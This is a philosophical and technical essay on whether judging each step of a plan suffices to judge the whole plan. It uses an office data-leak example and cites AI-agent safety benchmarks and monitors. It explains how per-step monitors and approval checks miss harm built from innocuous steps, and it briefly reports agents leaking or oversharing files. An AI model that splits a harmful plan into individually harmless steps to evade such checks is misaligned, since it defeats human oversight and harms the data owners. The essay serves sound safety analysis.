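# Whether a multi-step plan can be judged by judging its steps

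## Plans, steps and what it means for a judgment to be compositional

A plan is an ordered set of steps that someone means to carry out together. A step is one act in the plan, or one unit of reasoning in a written solution, that can be judged separately. People who must approve plans often review them one step at a time. For example, an auditor checks payments one by one, and the user of a coding program must approve each command before it runs. This assumes that judging every step amounts to judging the plan. The assumption can fail because some plans do harm even though nobody inspecting any single step would object to it.

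*PASTABench* (2026) is a collection of 1,139 records of AI agents at work, where an agent is an AI system that acts through tools such as a browser or an email account. It is motivated by a dilemma about when to judge an agent's actions. Evaluators who judge each action in isolation miss risk that builds up over several actions, while those who wait for the complete record reach their verdict too late for anyone to intervene.

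A trajectory is the record of the steps an agent actually took and the situations they led to. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, a flight-booking agent may say at the end of its trajectory that it has booked the flight, but the outcome depends on whether the database contains a reservation.

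An evaluator gives the judgment, and it can be a person, code that runs fixed checks, or an AI model. A reward model is an evaluator that developers train to score what an AI system does. They use its scores to train that system or to choose among its outputs. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes reward models that give one score to a complete response from process reward models, which score every step. The division into steps is partly a matter of convention. Some developers instruct the system to mark its own steps, while others split its text at points where the system was most uncertain how to continue. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) describes both practices and adds that a model scoring the whole response is a process reward model with a single step. Any claim that judgments of a plan's steps determine the judgment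 of the plan therefore assumes some division into steps, and it is trivially true if the whole plan counts as one step.

### A leak in three steps

Suppose an office assistant, human or software, does three things on a Friday afternoon:

- (e) exports the customer list into the week's report files;
- (p) makes a folder public;
- (s) saves a copy of the report files in that folder.

Exporting the list (e) is routine, the folder is empty when the assistant opens it to the public (p), and saving reports in a folder (s) is normal. Together the three steps put the customer list on the open internet, but no two of them do. Without (e), the public gets weekly figures that the company publishes anyway. Without (p), the list ends up in a private folder, and without (s), it never reaches the public folder. The order also matters, because a copy saved before the export does not contain the list.

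AI agents produce cases much like this one. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) open *SafetyDrift* with an agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it outside the company. In *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated workplaces, one agent found a folder of client contracts and shared all of it with two people. Harm that requires the full combination also occurs outside invented examples. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) reports a search for it among updates to the components of agent software. For each set of three updates, the researchers tested all eight combinations, from none to all three. They found failures, which they counted only when the full set broke a safety rule and the seven smaller combinations stayed safe. Software updates are not steps in a plan, but these updates, like the steps in the leak, caused harm only when all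 of them were combined.

### The definition and a test for it

Write J for an evaluator's judgment. J is compositional if there is a rule F such that, for every plan,

J(plan) = F(J(step 1), …, J(step n), arrangement).

The arrangement is the order and timing of the steps. F receives the verdicts on the steps and nothing else about them, and it must be the same for every plan. This definition adapts one from the philosophy of language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) states the traditional view that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts determine the meaning of the whole.

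Whether F exists depends on how much detail the judgments carry. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* illustrates the idea with the fact that the signs of two numbers determine the sign of their product. They do not determine the sign of their sum, since 5 + (−3) is positive and 3 + (−5) is negative. Judging medicine doses against a daily limit is like the sum. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents that operate computers, includes a nursery's plan to give a small child 5 ml of ibuprofen suspension four times in a day, against a limit of 15 ml a day. Each dose alone is within the limit, but the total is 20 ml. If two of the doses were 2 ml instead, each dose would still be within the limit, and the total would be 14 ml. The verdict on the day can therefore be worked out from the size of each dose in millilitres, but not from the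 verdict "within the limit" on each dose.

That swap is an instance of the substitution test, in which we replace one step with another that has the same judgment and keep the arrangement the same. If F exists, it receives the same inputs as before and must return the same verdict. So if the verdict on the plan changes, there is no F. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this argument for words, and notes that the converse also holds in languages where swapping synonyms never produces an ungrammatical sentence. For plans, the matching condition is that someone could still carry out the plan after the swap.

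In the office example, suppose we replace (p) with (p′), which makes a different empty folder public. Taken alone, (p) and (p′) are equally harmless. But the reports still go to the original folder, which now stays private, so nothing leaks. The step verdicts and their order are unchanged, but the verdict on the plan is reversed, so no rule can derive the plan's verdict from the step verdicts and their order.

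If the arrangement also recorded that (p) and (s) concern the same folder, F could then distinguish (p) from (p′), but it would still fail on this example. Suppose (e) is replaced with exporting the canteen menu into the report files. The verdict on that step is still "harmless" and every link between files and folders is the same, but the plan no longer causes a leak. Counting such relations as part of the arrangement has a precedent in the work of the philosopher Kit Fine. He holds that "Cicero is Cicero" and "Cicero is Tully" differ in meaning, although the two names mean the same, because the parts of the first sentence stand in a relation that the parts of the second lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies this view as "collective" compositionality.

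The most natural alternative is a register of approved steps, where a plan is safe exactly when all its steps are on the register. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contains a short proof, about AI agents working in pairs, that rules this out. The same argument applies to the office example when the customer list is already in the reports. Opening folder A and saving in folder B is safe, and so is opening B and saving in A, so the register would have to contain all four steps. It would then also approve opening A and saving in A, which is unsafe. A company can ban opening folders altogether, but that would also forbid many safe plans.

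Zhou and colleagues ran something close to a substitution test on people. In one of their tasks, an agent books a spa session for a woman who is 22 weeks pregnant and has been advised to avoid water above 38 °C. One page gives her condition and another gives the temperature of the hot tub, 40 °C. Each task has a benign twin that differs in a single fact, here a temperature of 32 °C. Two annotators first judged single pages. They saw a risk in 2 of 144 judgments on pages found only in the harmful versions, and in 3 of 144 on pages found only in the twins. Then they judged whole tasks, and would carry out none of the harmful ones as asked and 71 of 72 of the benign ones. So exchanging one innocuous-looking page for another reversed the verdict on the task. However, the pages did not always look equally safe. One annotator answered "unsure" on 20 of 72 pages from the harmful versions and on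 only 4 of 72 from the twins, typically because the item would be risky for some people. The test also exchanged pages that an agent reads rather than steps that it takes.

### Judgments in isolation and in context

All the step verdicts so far have been isolated judgments, which an evaluator makes without knowing the other steps. In a judgment in context, the evaluator knows the steps before the one being judged, and sometimes those planned after it. *ToolSafe* (2026) gives a formula for such judgments of AI agents' actions. A guard program receives the proposed action, the user's request, and the history of earlier actions and their results, then labels the action safe or unsafe. A competent guard that knows about (e) and (p) will reject (s), because saving the reports there would publish the customer list.

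Context can also include facts that are not steps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automatic check on the coding program's actions that looks up whether an upload's destination is public or private, because an upload that is routine when the destination is private is a leak when it is public.

Writers on the subject do not always distinguish the two sorts of judgment. Dhodapkar and Pishori describe steps that appear safe "in isolation", but their formula asks whether each action is safe given its "immediate context". Whether a step counts as safe can depend on how far back that context goes. If it includes the agent reading the confidential file, sending the email is not a safe step.

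With unlimited context, any numerical judgment of a plan can be written as a sum of step scores. Let V(t) be the judgment of the first t steps, with V(0) = 0, and give step t the score V(t) − V(t−1). In the sum of all n scores, everything cancels except V(n), the judgment of the plan. In the leak, the scores are 0, 0 and −1. Whichever step comes last gets the −1, so (p) gets it if the assistant opens the folder last. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the reward for a chain of reasoning as a sum of step rewards, each of which depends on all the steps so far. Such a sum is no evidence that the steps have values of their own.

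Very detailed step judgments make compositionality trivial in the same way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a language with no synonyms is automatically compositional, because the substitution test has nothing to swap. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science refers to a proof that any theory of meaning can take a compositional form if the meanings of the parts may be abstract enough. An evaluator whose "judgment" of a step was a complete description of it would pass every substitution test without providing any useful information. Calling a judgment compositional is informative only if one also says what the step judgments may contain and how much context they take into account.

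The possible views range from the strongest claim about how a plan's steps determine the judgment of the plan to the denial that they determine it.

| Judgment of the plan | What fixes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | The sum of isolated step scores, with no room for interactions between steps | The leak scores 0 + 0 + 0 and passes |
| Compositional by another fixed rule | For instance the minimum of the isolated scores | The worst of three harmless steps is harmless, so the leak passes |
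| Compositional only over judgments in context | A fixed rule applied to step judgments that take in earlier steps | The evaluator rejects the step that completes the leak |
| Not compositional | No fixed rule over the step judgments, isolated or in context | The assistant posts one customer's name a day; each addition is "negligible", and so is one more line of the canteen menu |

### Three questions

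Whether a plan's value depends only on the value of its steps is a fact about plans, independent of anyone's judgment. The leak suggests that a plan's value is not determined by the value of its steps in isolation. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a general result of this kind about capabilities. When a forbidden goal requires several capabilities at once, two agents that could never reach it separately may reach it together. The proof uses a deliberately minimal counterexample and leaves open how many harms require such a combination.

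In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had ten AI models choose which of two people was morally better, first with one act per person and then with two. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The summed ratings of two acts explained 73% of the variance in the ratings of people who had done both, but almost any rule that gives some weight to every act would fit about as well. When the sums were nearly equal, all ten models rated someone with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong above someone with two minor virtues, by 35 points on average. So the models do not simply add up the acts, although a fixed rule that gives extra weight to extreme acts might still describe their judgments.

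People may also treat plans and steps differently. Anthropic reports that users of its coding program reject 39% of the plans it proposes and 3% of its requests to take a single action. But users may reject a plan because it is clumsy and approve single actions out of habit, so these figures do not show that people judge the same content differently as a plan than as separate steps.

An experiment by Zhou and colleagues bears on what a judge who sees only steps can know. They showed an AI model either single pages from their tasks or the full set. With the full set, the model scored 0.88 to 0.92 at distinguishing harmful tasks from their benign counterparts, where 0 means no separation. With only the page about the person or only the page about the item, it scored 0.00 on average.

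Dhodapkar and Pishori tested a compromise between bare verdicts and full context. Their monitor, a program that watches an agent and flags harmful behaviour, labels each action by the sensitivity of the data, the power of the tool and whether the agent could undo the action. It also keeps track of the most sensitive data and the most powerful tool so far. On 72 test trajectories, it caught 94.7% of violations and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the safe trajectories. An AI judge with no memory of earlier steps caught 52.6%, with 38.2% false alarms. This gap overstates the monitor's advantage, because largely the same rules were used to run the monitor and to decide which trajectories counted as violations. Those rules also don't distinguish an email containing the sensitive data from one containing a properly cleaned summary.

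Even seeing every step may not be enough to judge a plan. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a user asking an agent to share an onboarding folder with a colleague. Human resources has temporarily put a restricted file in the folder under an innocent title, and nothing the agent can see reveals the restriction.

Answering one of the three questions does not settle the others. The day's total of ibuprofen is the sum of the doses, but a nurse who is told only that each of four doses is "within the limit" cannot tell whether the total is safe. A guard who remembers the earlier steps can stop the leak, even though no single step causes the harm by itself.

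For the question about value, the answer is yes if the values of the steps and their arrangement determine the value of every plan. It is no if swapping a step for another of equal value ever changes the plan's value. For the question about practice, the answer is yes if an evaluator's verdicts on plans stay the same when steps are swapped for others the evaluator rates equally, whether or not those verdicts are right. For the question about knowledge, the answer is no if even one acceptable plan and one harmful plan look the same to a judge who sees only the steps, and yes otherwise.

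## When the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts

Suppose each step in the office example is worth +1 to the company. The sales team can use the exported customer list (e), the public folder saves outsiders a phone call (p), and the saved reports are easy to find (s). Suppose also that leaking the list is worth −50. Then any one step is worth 1, any two are worth 2, and all three, which together leak the list, are worth 3 − 50 = −47.

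The values of the separate steps add up to +3, which is not the value of this plan. Economists have worked out when the values of the parts do add up to the value of the whole, first for bundles of goods and then for consumption over time. Philosophers have argued about the same conditions for the parts of a good life and the reasons behind an act.

### Separability

A group of steps is separable if the ranking of the options for those steps stays the same however we fix the other steps. In the office, saving the reports raises the total from 1 to 2 if the assistant has only exported the list, but lowers it from 2 to −47 if the assistant has also made the folder public. Whether saving is better depends on the other steps, so (s) is not separable from them.

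Additive values are always separable, because the steps that two plans share add the same amount to both and so don't affect the comparison. The converse holds under further assumptions, which the economist Gérard Debreu gave in 1960 in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*. Suppose a ranking covers combinations of at least three factors, each of which makes some difference, and has no sudden jumps as the amounts change. If every group of factors is separable, then each factor has a scoring function such that one combination ranks above another exactly when its total score is higher. The functions are unique apart from the choice of unit and zero point.

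With only two factors, separability is not enough. Suppose x hours of writing and y hours of editing are worth x + y plus the smaller of the two. More of either is always better, so each factor is separable. Now compare some combinations, giving the hours of writing first:

- (0, 3) and (1, 1) are both worth 3;
- (1, 4) and (1.5, 3) are both worth 6.

If scores f for writing and g for editing added up correctly, then f(0) + g(3) = f(1) + g(1), and f(1) + g(4) = f(1.5) + g(3). Adding the two equations and cancelling leaves f(0) + g(4) = f(1.5) + g(1). But (0, 4) is worth 4 and (1.5, 1) is worth 3.5, so no such scores exist.

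Values that do not add on one scale may add on another. If three steps succeed independently, each with probability 0.9, the plan succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. The probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add. No rescaling makes the values in the leak example additive, because rescaling preserves the ranking of plans, and that ranking violates separability. Debreu's theorem does not cover steps that one either takes or skips, because they cannot vary continuously, but additive values are separable for those steps too.

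Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, took up preferences over consumption that continues into an infinite future. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, reduce the core of his theory to two conditions:

- Initial-tradeoff independence: how someone ranks combinations of consumption for today and tomorrow does not depend on what comes later.
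- Stationarity: if two programmes start with the same consumption, then dropping it and moving everything else forward by one period does not change which programme is better.

Together with some technical conditions, these hold exactly when the value of a programme is a discounted sum,

u(x₁) + ρu(x₂) + ρ²u(x₃) + …,

with the same function u in every period and a discount factor ρ between 0 and 1. Only the first two periods have to be separable from the rest. Stationarity extends this to later periods, because it allows us to drop any shared opening. Koopmans's own version had a flaw. He never specified which programmes his preferences ranked, and his axioms had the unintended consequence that utility must be bounded. Bleichrodt and colleagues fixed this by admitting only programmes in which the sufficiently remote future makes little difference.

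Plans can easily violate initial-tradeoff independence. Suppose the assistant exports either the customer list or the canteen menu on Monday, and saves the reports to a folder on Tuesday. Exporting the list is better if the folder stays private on Wednesday, because the list is more useful, but exporting the menu is better if the assistant makes the folder public. So the best choice for Monday and Tuesday depends on what the assistant does with the folder on Wednesday.

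### Measuring interactions

Separability either holds or fails. A decomposition of the plan's value also tells us where it fails and by how much. Let v(S) be the value of carrying out exactly the steps in the set S, in the order (e), (p), (s). There is only one way to give every set of steps T a number m(T) such that, for every S,

v(S) = the sum of m(T) over all subsets T of S.

We can find these numbers by starting with the smallest sets. Doing nothing is worth 0, so m of the empty set is 0. For a single step, m is the value of that step alone. For each larger set, m is the set's value minus the sum of m over all the smaller sets inside it.

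| Steps carried out | Value v | Already accounted for by smaller sets | Remainder m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one step | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Any two steps | 2 | 1 + 1 | 0 |
| All three steps | −47 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 | −50 |

When T has two or more members, m(T) is an interaction, the part of the value that comes from the combination and not from any member alone. Value is additive exactly when every interaction is zero. In the leak, m(e,p,s) = −50 but every pair has zero interaction, so an auditor who checked every pair of steps would find nothing wrong.

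Additivity is a strong claim because it requires every interaction between steps to be zero, and a plan with 20 steps has 20 single-step values and 1,048,555 possible interactions. The numbers also depend on the order of the steps. For example, the −50 disappears if the assistant saves the reports before exporting the list.

### Why additivity in context is nearly free

Any numerical value given to a plan is the sum of its steps' scores if each step's score is the change it makes to the value so far. In our example, (e), (p) and (s) score +1, +1 and −49. An auditor reviewing the finished plan can count the steps in any order, even one that would not have caused the leak. If she values (p) and (s) together and then adds (e), (e) scores −49. Whichever step she counts last gets that score, and the total is always −47.

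She could avoid the arbitrary choice by averaging over all six orders of counting. This average is the Shapley value, which cooperative game theory uses to divide a joint gain or loss. Each step gets −49 in two of the six orders and +1 in the other four, so its average is −15⅔. But to calculate this she needs the value of every subset of the steps, including the whole plan, whose value she wanted to learn from the steps.

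The same issue arises in reinforcement learning, a method of training AI agents with numerical rewards. According to the "reward hypothesis", any goal can be described as maximizing the expected sum of rewards that an agent receives along the way. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what this requires of a goal. They start from preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. Four standard axioms guarantee that these preferences have a utility function:

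- any two gambles are comparable;
- preferences do not run in a circle;
- mixing the same third option into two gambles does not change which is better;
- if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

None of these axioms is about steps, but they are enough to make the reward hypothesis true, because a designer can set the reward for each step to the change in the utility of the history so far. However, Bowling and colleagues point out that calculating this reward generally requires a complete memory of the history.

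They therefore ask when a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's latest observation and action, is enough. This requires a fifth axiom. For each step t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that putting t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their utilities by γ(t). The leak violates this axiom. Making the folder public and saving the reports is worth 2, and only making the folder public is worth 1, so the difference is +1. If we put the export in front of both, they are worth −47 and 2, so the difference is −49 and the multiplier would have to be −49, which is not between 0 and 1.

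Treating a plan's value as the sum of its steps' values assumes very little if the steps are judged in context, but it is a substantial claim about the plan if they are judged in isolation. Even when steps are judged in context, it assumes that plans have numerical values. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that encoding a goal as a reward rules out goals with incomparable values.

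Philosophers who compare reasons to weights on a scale have noticed the same freedom. In *A Holist Balance Scale*, Tucker (2022) imagines an act that could benefit Bert, Ernie or both. Benefiting either man alone is a reason of weight 10, but the two benefits together weigh only 18. In the terms above, the interaction is −2. Tucker can still add the weights because he holds that each reason weakens the other, so that each weighs 9 in this context. He thinks we can discover the weights that reasons have by default by working backward from verdicts about which acts are permissible, much as he argues scientists do. Weights found this way are informative only if they also predict the verdicts in new cases, because with enough freedom to adjust weights to their context, one could make them add up to any total.

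### Organic unities and the additive fallacy

In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore warned against assuming that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. He called wholes for which this is false "organic unities". Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, illustrates positive interaction between parts with mediocre footballers who play well together and can beat a team of brilliant individualists. His example of negative interaction is tasty ingredients that can make a disgusting dish.

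The assumption is easy to make without noticing. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, accused moral philosophers of relying on it in "contrast arguments", which compare two cases that differ in only one factor. Brown recounts the best-known example, due to James Rachels, in which a man sets out to drown his cousin. In one version he does it, and in the other he finds the cousin already drowning and stands by. The man seems equally bad in both versions. Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself, and so cannot make active euthanasia worse than passive euthanasia.

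This follows only if the factor contributes the same amount in every case. The difference a factor makes is its own value plus the value of its interactions with the other factors present. Killing might interact with the patient's consent or the killer's motive, in which case it could make no difference in the drowning case and a large difference in a hospital. People who test steps can make the same mistake. A tester who adds (s) to a plan containing only (e) sees the value go up by 1, but learns nothing about what (s) does when the folder is public.

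A view often attributed to Kant shows how an interaction can reverse the effect of a factor. On this view it is better for a virtuous person to be happy than unhappy, but better for a vicious person to be unhappy. Brown illustrates the ranking with these values:

| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 6 | 4 |
| Vicious | 0 | 2 |

Happiness adds 2 in the first row and subtracts 2 in the second, so no single value for happiness can be right in both.

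### Brown's argument

Brown thinks that many supposed counterexamples to additivity, including this one, use a bad definition of it. He works with propositions and begins with the naive rule that the value of "X and Y" is the value of X plus the value of Y. If Y is the same proposition as X, then "X and Y" is just X, so the rule implies that v(X) = 2v(X), and therefore that v(X) = 0. Nothing would then have any value, good or bad. Brown credits the philosopher Graham Oddie with showing that this kind of additivity leads to absurdity.

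The naive rule fails because it counts some parts twice. Brown takes the parts of a proposition to be the propositions it entails. "She is virtuous" and "she is happy" both entail "she is virtuous or happy", so adding their values counts that shared part twice. Tucker makes the same point with weight. The weight of a phone plus the weight of its processor is more than the phone weighs.

Brown's repaired rule adds to X only the part of "X and Y" that does not overlap with X. That part is "not X, or Y":

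v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(not X, or Y).

The repaired rule places no constraint on the values of complete descriptions. Whatever values someone gives to these, Brown can choose values for the parts that add up to them. In the Kantian example there are four complete descriptions of the person, and the smallest parts are their negations. His formula gives them these values:

- "not both virtuous and happy": −2;
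- "not both virtuous and unhappy": 0;
- "not both vicious and unhappy": 2;
- "not both vicious and happy": 4.

If someone is virtuous and happy, the last three are true of her, and their values add up to 0 + 2 + 4 = 6. If she is vicious and happy, the first three are true, and their values add up to −2 + 0 + 2 = 0. The other two totals are also correct.

One may object that this is cheating, because the values of the parts should explain the value of the whole. Brown answers that he is concerned only with whether the sums match. But that is not enough for somebody reviewing a plan, who needs to work out the plan's value from its steps, because Brown's construction starts from the values of the wholes.

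### Are steps the kind of part that matters?

Brown concludes that additivity is significant only where at least some parts are "complete", meaning that they can exist on their own. The proposition "she is virtuous or unhappy" cannot be true by itself, because some more specific state of affairs always makes it true. But someone can cut out a quarter of a painting and hang it on a wall, so the value of that quarter matters in its own right. If a painting is good because its two halves contrast, additivity is false of the painting, because neither half contains the contrast. Brown says that parts of a song are also complete, since a band can play the introduction and then stop.

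Most steps in a plan pass this test. The assistant can export the list and go home, which is itself a plan worth +1. Every other subset of the three steps is also a plan with its own value, so we cannot choose the values of the parts to make them add up to the total. If the values were additive, the whole plan would be worth 3, but it is worth −47. The values of the parts also matter in practice. Brown's painter can crop a bad painting to keep its one good corner, and a manager can remove (p) from the plan and keep the other two steps, which are worth 2 together.

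Some steps, though, cannot occur on their own. A person cannot send a draft before someone has written it, and "therefore x = 4" is not an argument without the lines before it. Because such steps occur only as part of something longer, there is no fact about what they are worth alone. This leaves more room to choose values for them that add up to the value of the whole.

The same goes for steps in context. "Saving the reports after exporting the list and making the folder public" cannot happen unless the other two steps have happened, so it is incomplete in Brown's sense. That is why we were free to give it the value −49. Additivity is therefore a substantive claim in the same cases under Brown's thesis as under the arithmetic of added values. Brown discusses only intrinsic value, the value a thing has in itself, whereas exporting a list is mainly valuable for its effects. But the argument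 seems to carry over, because it depends on whether the step can occur without the others.

### Can we always find values that add up?

In his blog post *Is value additive?*, Schwarz defends additivity more directly. He thinks that whenever it seems to fail, we have misidentified what ultimately matters. He likes cycling and listening to music but dislikes doing both at once, because he also cares about being able to concentrate on what he is doing. In the Kantian example, what matters besides virtue is that people get what they deserve.

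Brown's numbers can be written as a sum, with no interaction between virtue and happiness, if desert counts as a separate factor. Being virtuous adds 4 points, and getting what one deserves adds 2. A virtuous person then gets 6 if happy and 4 if unhappy, and a vicious person gets 2 if unhappy and 0 if happy.

Schwarz treats additivity as a rule for thinking systematically about value, not a discovery about it. He accepts that additivity is compatible with any values for complete states of affairs, since in the worst case the complete state is the only thing that ultimately matters. He regards separability as the real constraint. On this constraint, replacing one component with another should always change the total in the same direction, and if it does not, we have missed a component.

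However, separability produces a sum only under some background assumptions, and a commenter on the post argued that one of these is an ethical claim. If the happiness or unhappiness of deserving people always matters more than that of undeserving people, the possible values form two groups with a gap between them, but the usual theorem assumes there is no gap. Schwarz agreed that this assumption could fail, but suggested that it might not be a serious constraint.

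We can treat the leak in the same way. The company values each of the three small benefits at 1 and the loss of its customer list's privacy at −50, so the total is 1 + 1 + 1 − 50 = −47. But "the list is now public" is not a property of any one step, so the reviewer has to look at all three steps together to know whether it is true. Schwarz's method helps a company decide what its goals are, but it does not help someone who has only a verdict on each step.

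Separability also risks becoming trivial. We cannot hold all three steps fixed and vary whether the leak happens, so we cannot test whether the leak makes the same difference regardless of the steps. Oddie, as Brown reports, avoids this by requiring that the factors can occur in every combination. His version of additivity then rules out, for example, the view that being both virtuous and happy is better than the other three combinations, and that those three are equally good. A leak that takes two otherwise neutral steps is not additive in Oddie's sense either, because one combination is worse than the other three, which are equally good.

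### Verdicts from a sum and a threshold

Often we only need to decide whether to go ahead with a plan, not find its exact value. Keeling (2021), in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, argues that adding the values of the parts is inadequate even for this seemingly easier task. In the model he criticizes, each factor counts as +1 if present and −1 if absent. We multiply each number by a weight, add the results, and approve the act if the total is above zero.

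Sometimes two factors are both necessary. In Keeling's example, a witness should confirm an accusation only if doing so is both honest and just. In other cases, either factor is enough. For example, you should give money to a homeless person if it is kind, if you promised your grandmother that you would, or both. Suppose each factor has a weight of 1, which is added if the factor is present and subtracted if it is absent. The total is then 2 if both are present, 0 if only one is, and −2 if neither is. A total of 0 must count as failing where both factors are necessary, but as passing where either is enough.

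Unequal weights do not help. If a pass requires a total strictly above zero, either factor alone is enough only if w₁ − w₂ and w₂ − w₁ are both positive, which is impossible because they add up to zero. If a total of exactly zero also counts as a pass, the same reasoning rules out cases where both factors are necessary. So the model can represent either kind of case, but not both.

Even when the value of a plan is not a sum, a sum with a threshold can sometimes give the right verdict. We could fix the sum by moving the threshold, requiring a total above 1 in the witness's case and above −1 in the case of the homeless person. Keeling objects that something other than the reasons would then decide what we ought to do, and that we could not choose the right threshold without already knowing which kind of case we were in. The first objection matters for a theory of reasons, but less for designing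 an alarm, since every alarm needs a threshold. For example, an alarm that gives one point each to (e), (p) and (s) and sounds at three points goes off for the leak and for none of the seven smaller combinations.

The alarm cannot always separate plans that leak from plans that don't. It fails in the same two-folder case as the register of approved steps. The customer list is already in the reports, and there is a leak exactly when the assistant saves them in the folder it has made public. The alarm must go off for "open A, save in A" and for "open B, save in B", so the four steps' scores must add up to at least twice the threshold. It must stay silent for "open A, save in B" and for "open B, save in A", which contain the same four steps, so the same total must also be less than twice the threshold. No choice of scores and threshold can satisfy both requirements.

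Keeling gives an equivalent proof about a bomb that explodes if two switches are in opposite positions. He does not base his dilemma on this case, because a defender of additivity can reply that the real reason to panic is the explosion, not the position of either switch. A reviewer who can only score each switch separately cannot make that reply.

### What rewards for single steps can express

The folder problem also limits what a designer can teach an agent by rewarding single steps. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies rewards that depend only on the agent's present situation, its action and possibly the next situation. The paper considers three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies (rules that tell the agent what to do in each situation), a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each, it proves that there are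 tasks no such reward can express.

One of their examples has two situations and two actions, and the agent should use each action in exactly one of the situations. The folder problem has the same form. The agent first chooses which folder to make public and then which folder to save in, and it should choose different ones. Write AB for opening A and saving in B, and suppose the reward for saving does not depend on which folder the agent opened. The four policies then satisfy

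value(AB) + value(BA) = value(AA) + value(BB),

because each side adds up the same four rewards. If AB and BA both have the highest possible value, then AA and BB must have it too. The agent earns just as much for leaking the list as for keeping it safe.

In another of their examples, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Rewards for single moves cannot make the four acceptable policies better than all others, because the agent's position alone does not show which way it has been going.

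Some of these limits depend on whether all acceptable policies must be equally good. Suppose an agent may use action 2 in either of two situations but not in both. Abel and colleagues show that no reward makes the three acceptable policies equally good and the fourth, which uses action 2 in both situations, worse. If the acceptable policies may differ in value, we can simply give a slightly lower reward for action 2 each time. This works like the alarm threshold, but it gives the agent a reason to avoid action 2 even when it is harmless.

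It is much easier to teach an agent one particular policy. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a reward that does this, +1 whenever the agent follows the policy and −1 whenever it does not. Abel and colleagues count a few single policies as inexpressible, but one of their examples fails only because another policy differs in a situation the agent never reaches. The serious difficulties arise when several ways of acting are acceptable but mixtures of them are not.

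To see how common such tasks are, the researchers generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four situations and three actions. For each setting, they sampled 200 sets and checked whether any reward could express each one. In nearly all settings some sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. These results do not show how often the problem occurs in practice, because random sets of policies are not a sample of the tasks people care about. A designer can check a particular task with the researchers' efficient algorithm, which finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. She needs to know the environment, however, because some tasks are expressible in each of two environments but not by the same reward in both. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions for three further classes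 of task, including those with several objectives and those where the designer cares about risk.

All these results depend on what the description of a situation includes. If it included the whole history, a designer could express any numerical goal by rewarding each step for the value it adds. Abel and colleagues leave such rewards aside, partly because the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length. With four possible actions at each step, there are about a trillion sequences of 20 actions. But much less than the whole history is often enough. To penalize the leak in the office, the designer needs the description to include only whether the report files contain the customer list, whether the folder is public, and whether a copy of the list is already in it. The designer can then attach the −49 to saving the list in a public folder, and to making a folder public when the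 list is inside.

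## Can permissible acts make up an impermissible sequence?

An act is permissible if doing it would not be wrong. Suppose either of two medicines would cure a patient, but taking both would kill him. His doctor may give him either medicine but not both. Philosophers disagree about whether such a sequence needs its own moral verdict or whether the verdicts on the individual acts already cover it.

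### Portmore's argument

The philosopher Douglas Portmore thinks that sequences need their own verdicts. He summarized his argument in the comments under *Portmore on Possibilism* (2009), a blog post in which Richard Chappell criticized a draft of his book:

1. We make moral judgments about sequences of acts, for example that it would be wrong to give the patient one medicine and then the other.
2. A moral theory should account for the moral judgments we make.
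3. Permissibility does not carry over from acts to their conjunction, so two acts can each be permissible when doing both is not.
4. Therefore a theory that rates only single acts leaves some of our moral judgments unexplained.

The third premise looks safe, because many other predicates can apply to each of two things without applying to both together. *Agglomeration of 'Ought'* gives the example of Alice, who can afford a Prius and can afford a Camry but may not be able to afford both. Drinking is usually permissible, and so is driving home, but driving home after drinking is not.

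Portmore also appeals to imperfect duties, which leave us some freedom about when or how to fulfil them. Suppose you must give to charity either at the office or at home. You may decline at either place, but not at both. Portmore interprets the duty as a ban on that sequence.

### Chappell's reply

Chappell answered in a second post, *Ethics without Act-Sequences* (2009), that the third premise holds only for loosely described acts. "Driving home" covers both driving sober and driving drunk. If we describe each act with its circumstances, one of them, driving home drunk, is wrong by itself. Likewise, it is wrong to give the second medicine to a patient who has already had the first, and wrong to decline at home after declining at the office. Chappell expects every wrong sequence to contain at least one such act. He also thinks that people who say one shouldn't drink and drive mean only that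 driving drunk is wrong. If somebody insisted that the whole sequence was wrong as well, he would not know what they were adding.

If we assume that one wrong step makes a sequence wrong, Chappell's reply implies that a sequence is wrong exactly when at least one of its steps is wrong given the others. In the office leak, saving the reports is the wrong step.

Chappell's reply also suggests a more careful principle of agglomeration, under which doing two acts is permissible if each is permissible whether or not the agent does the other. The two medicines are not a counterexample, because giving either one is permissible only if the doctor does not give the other.

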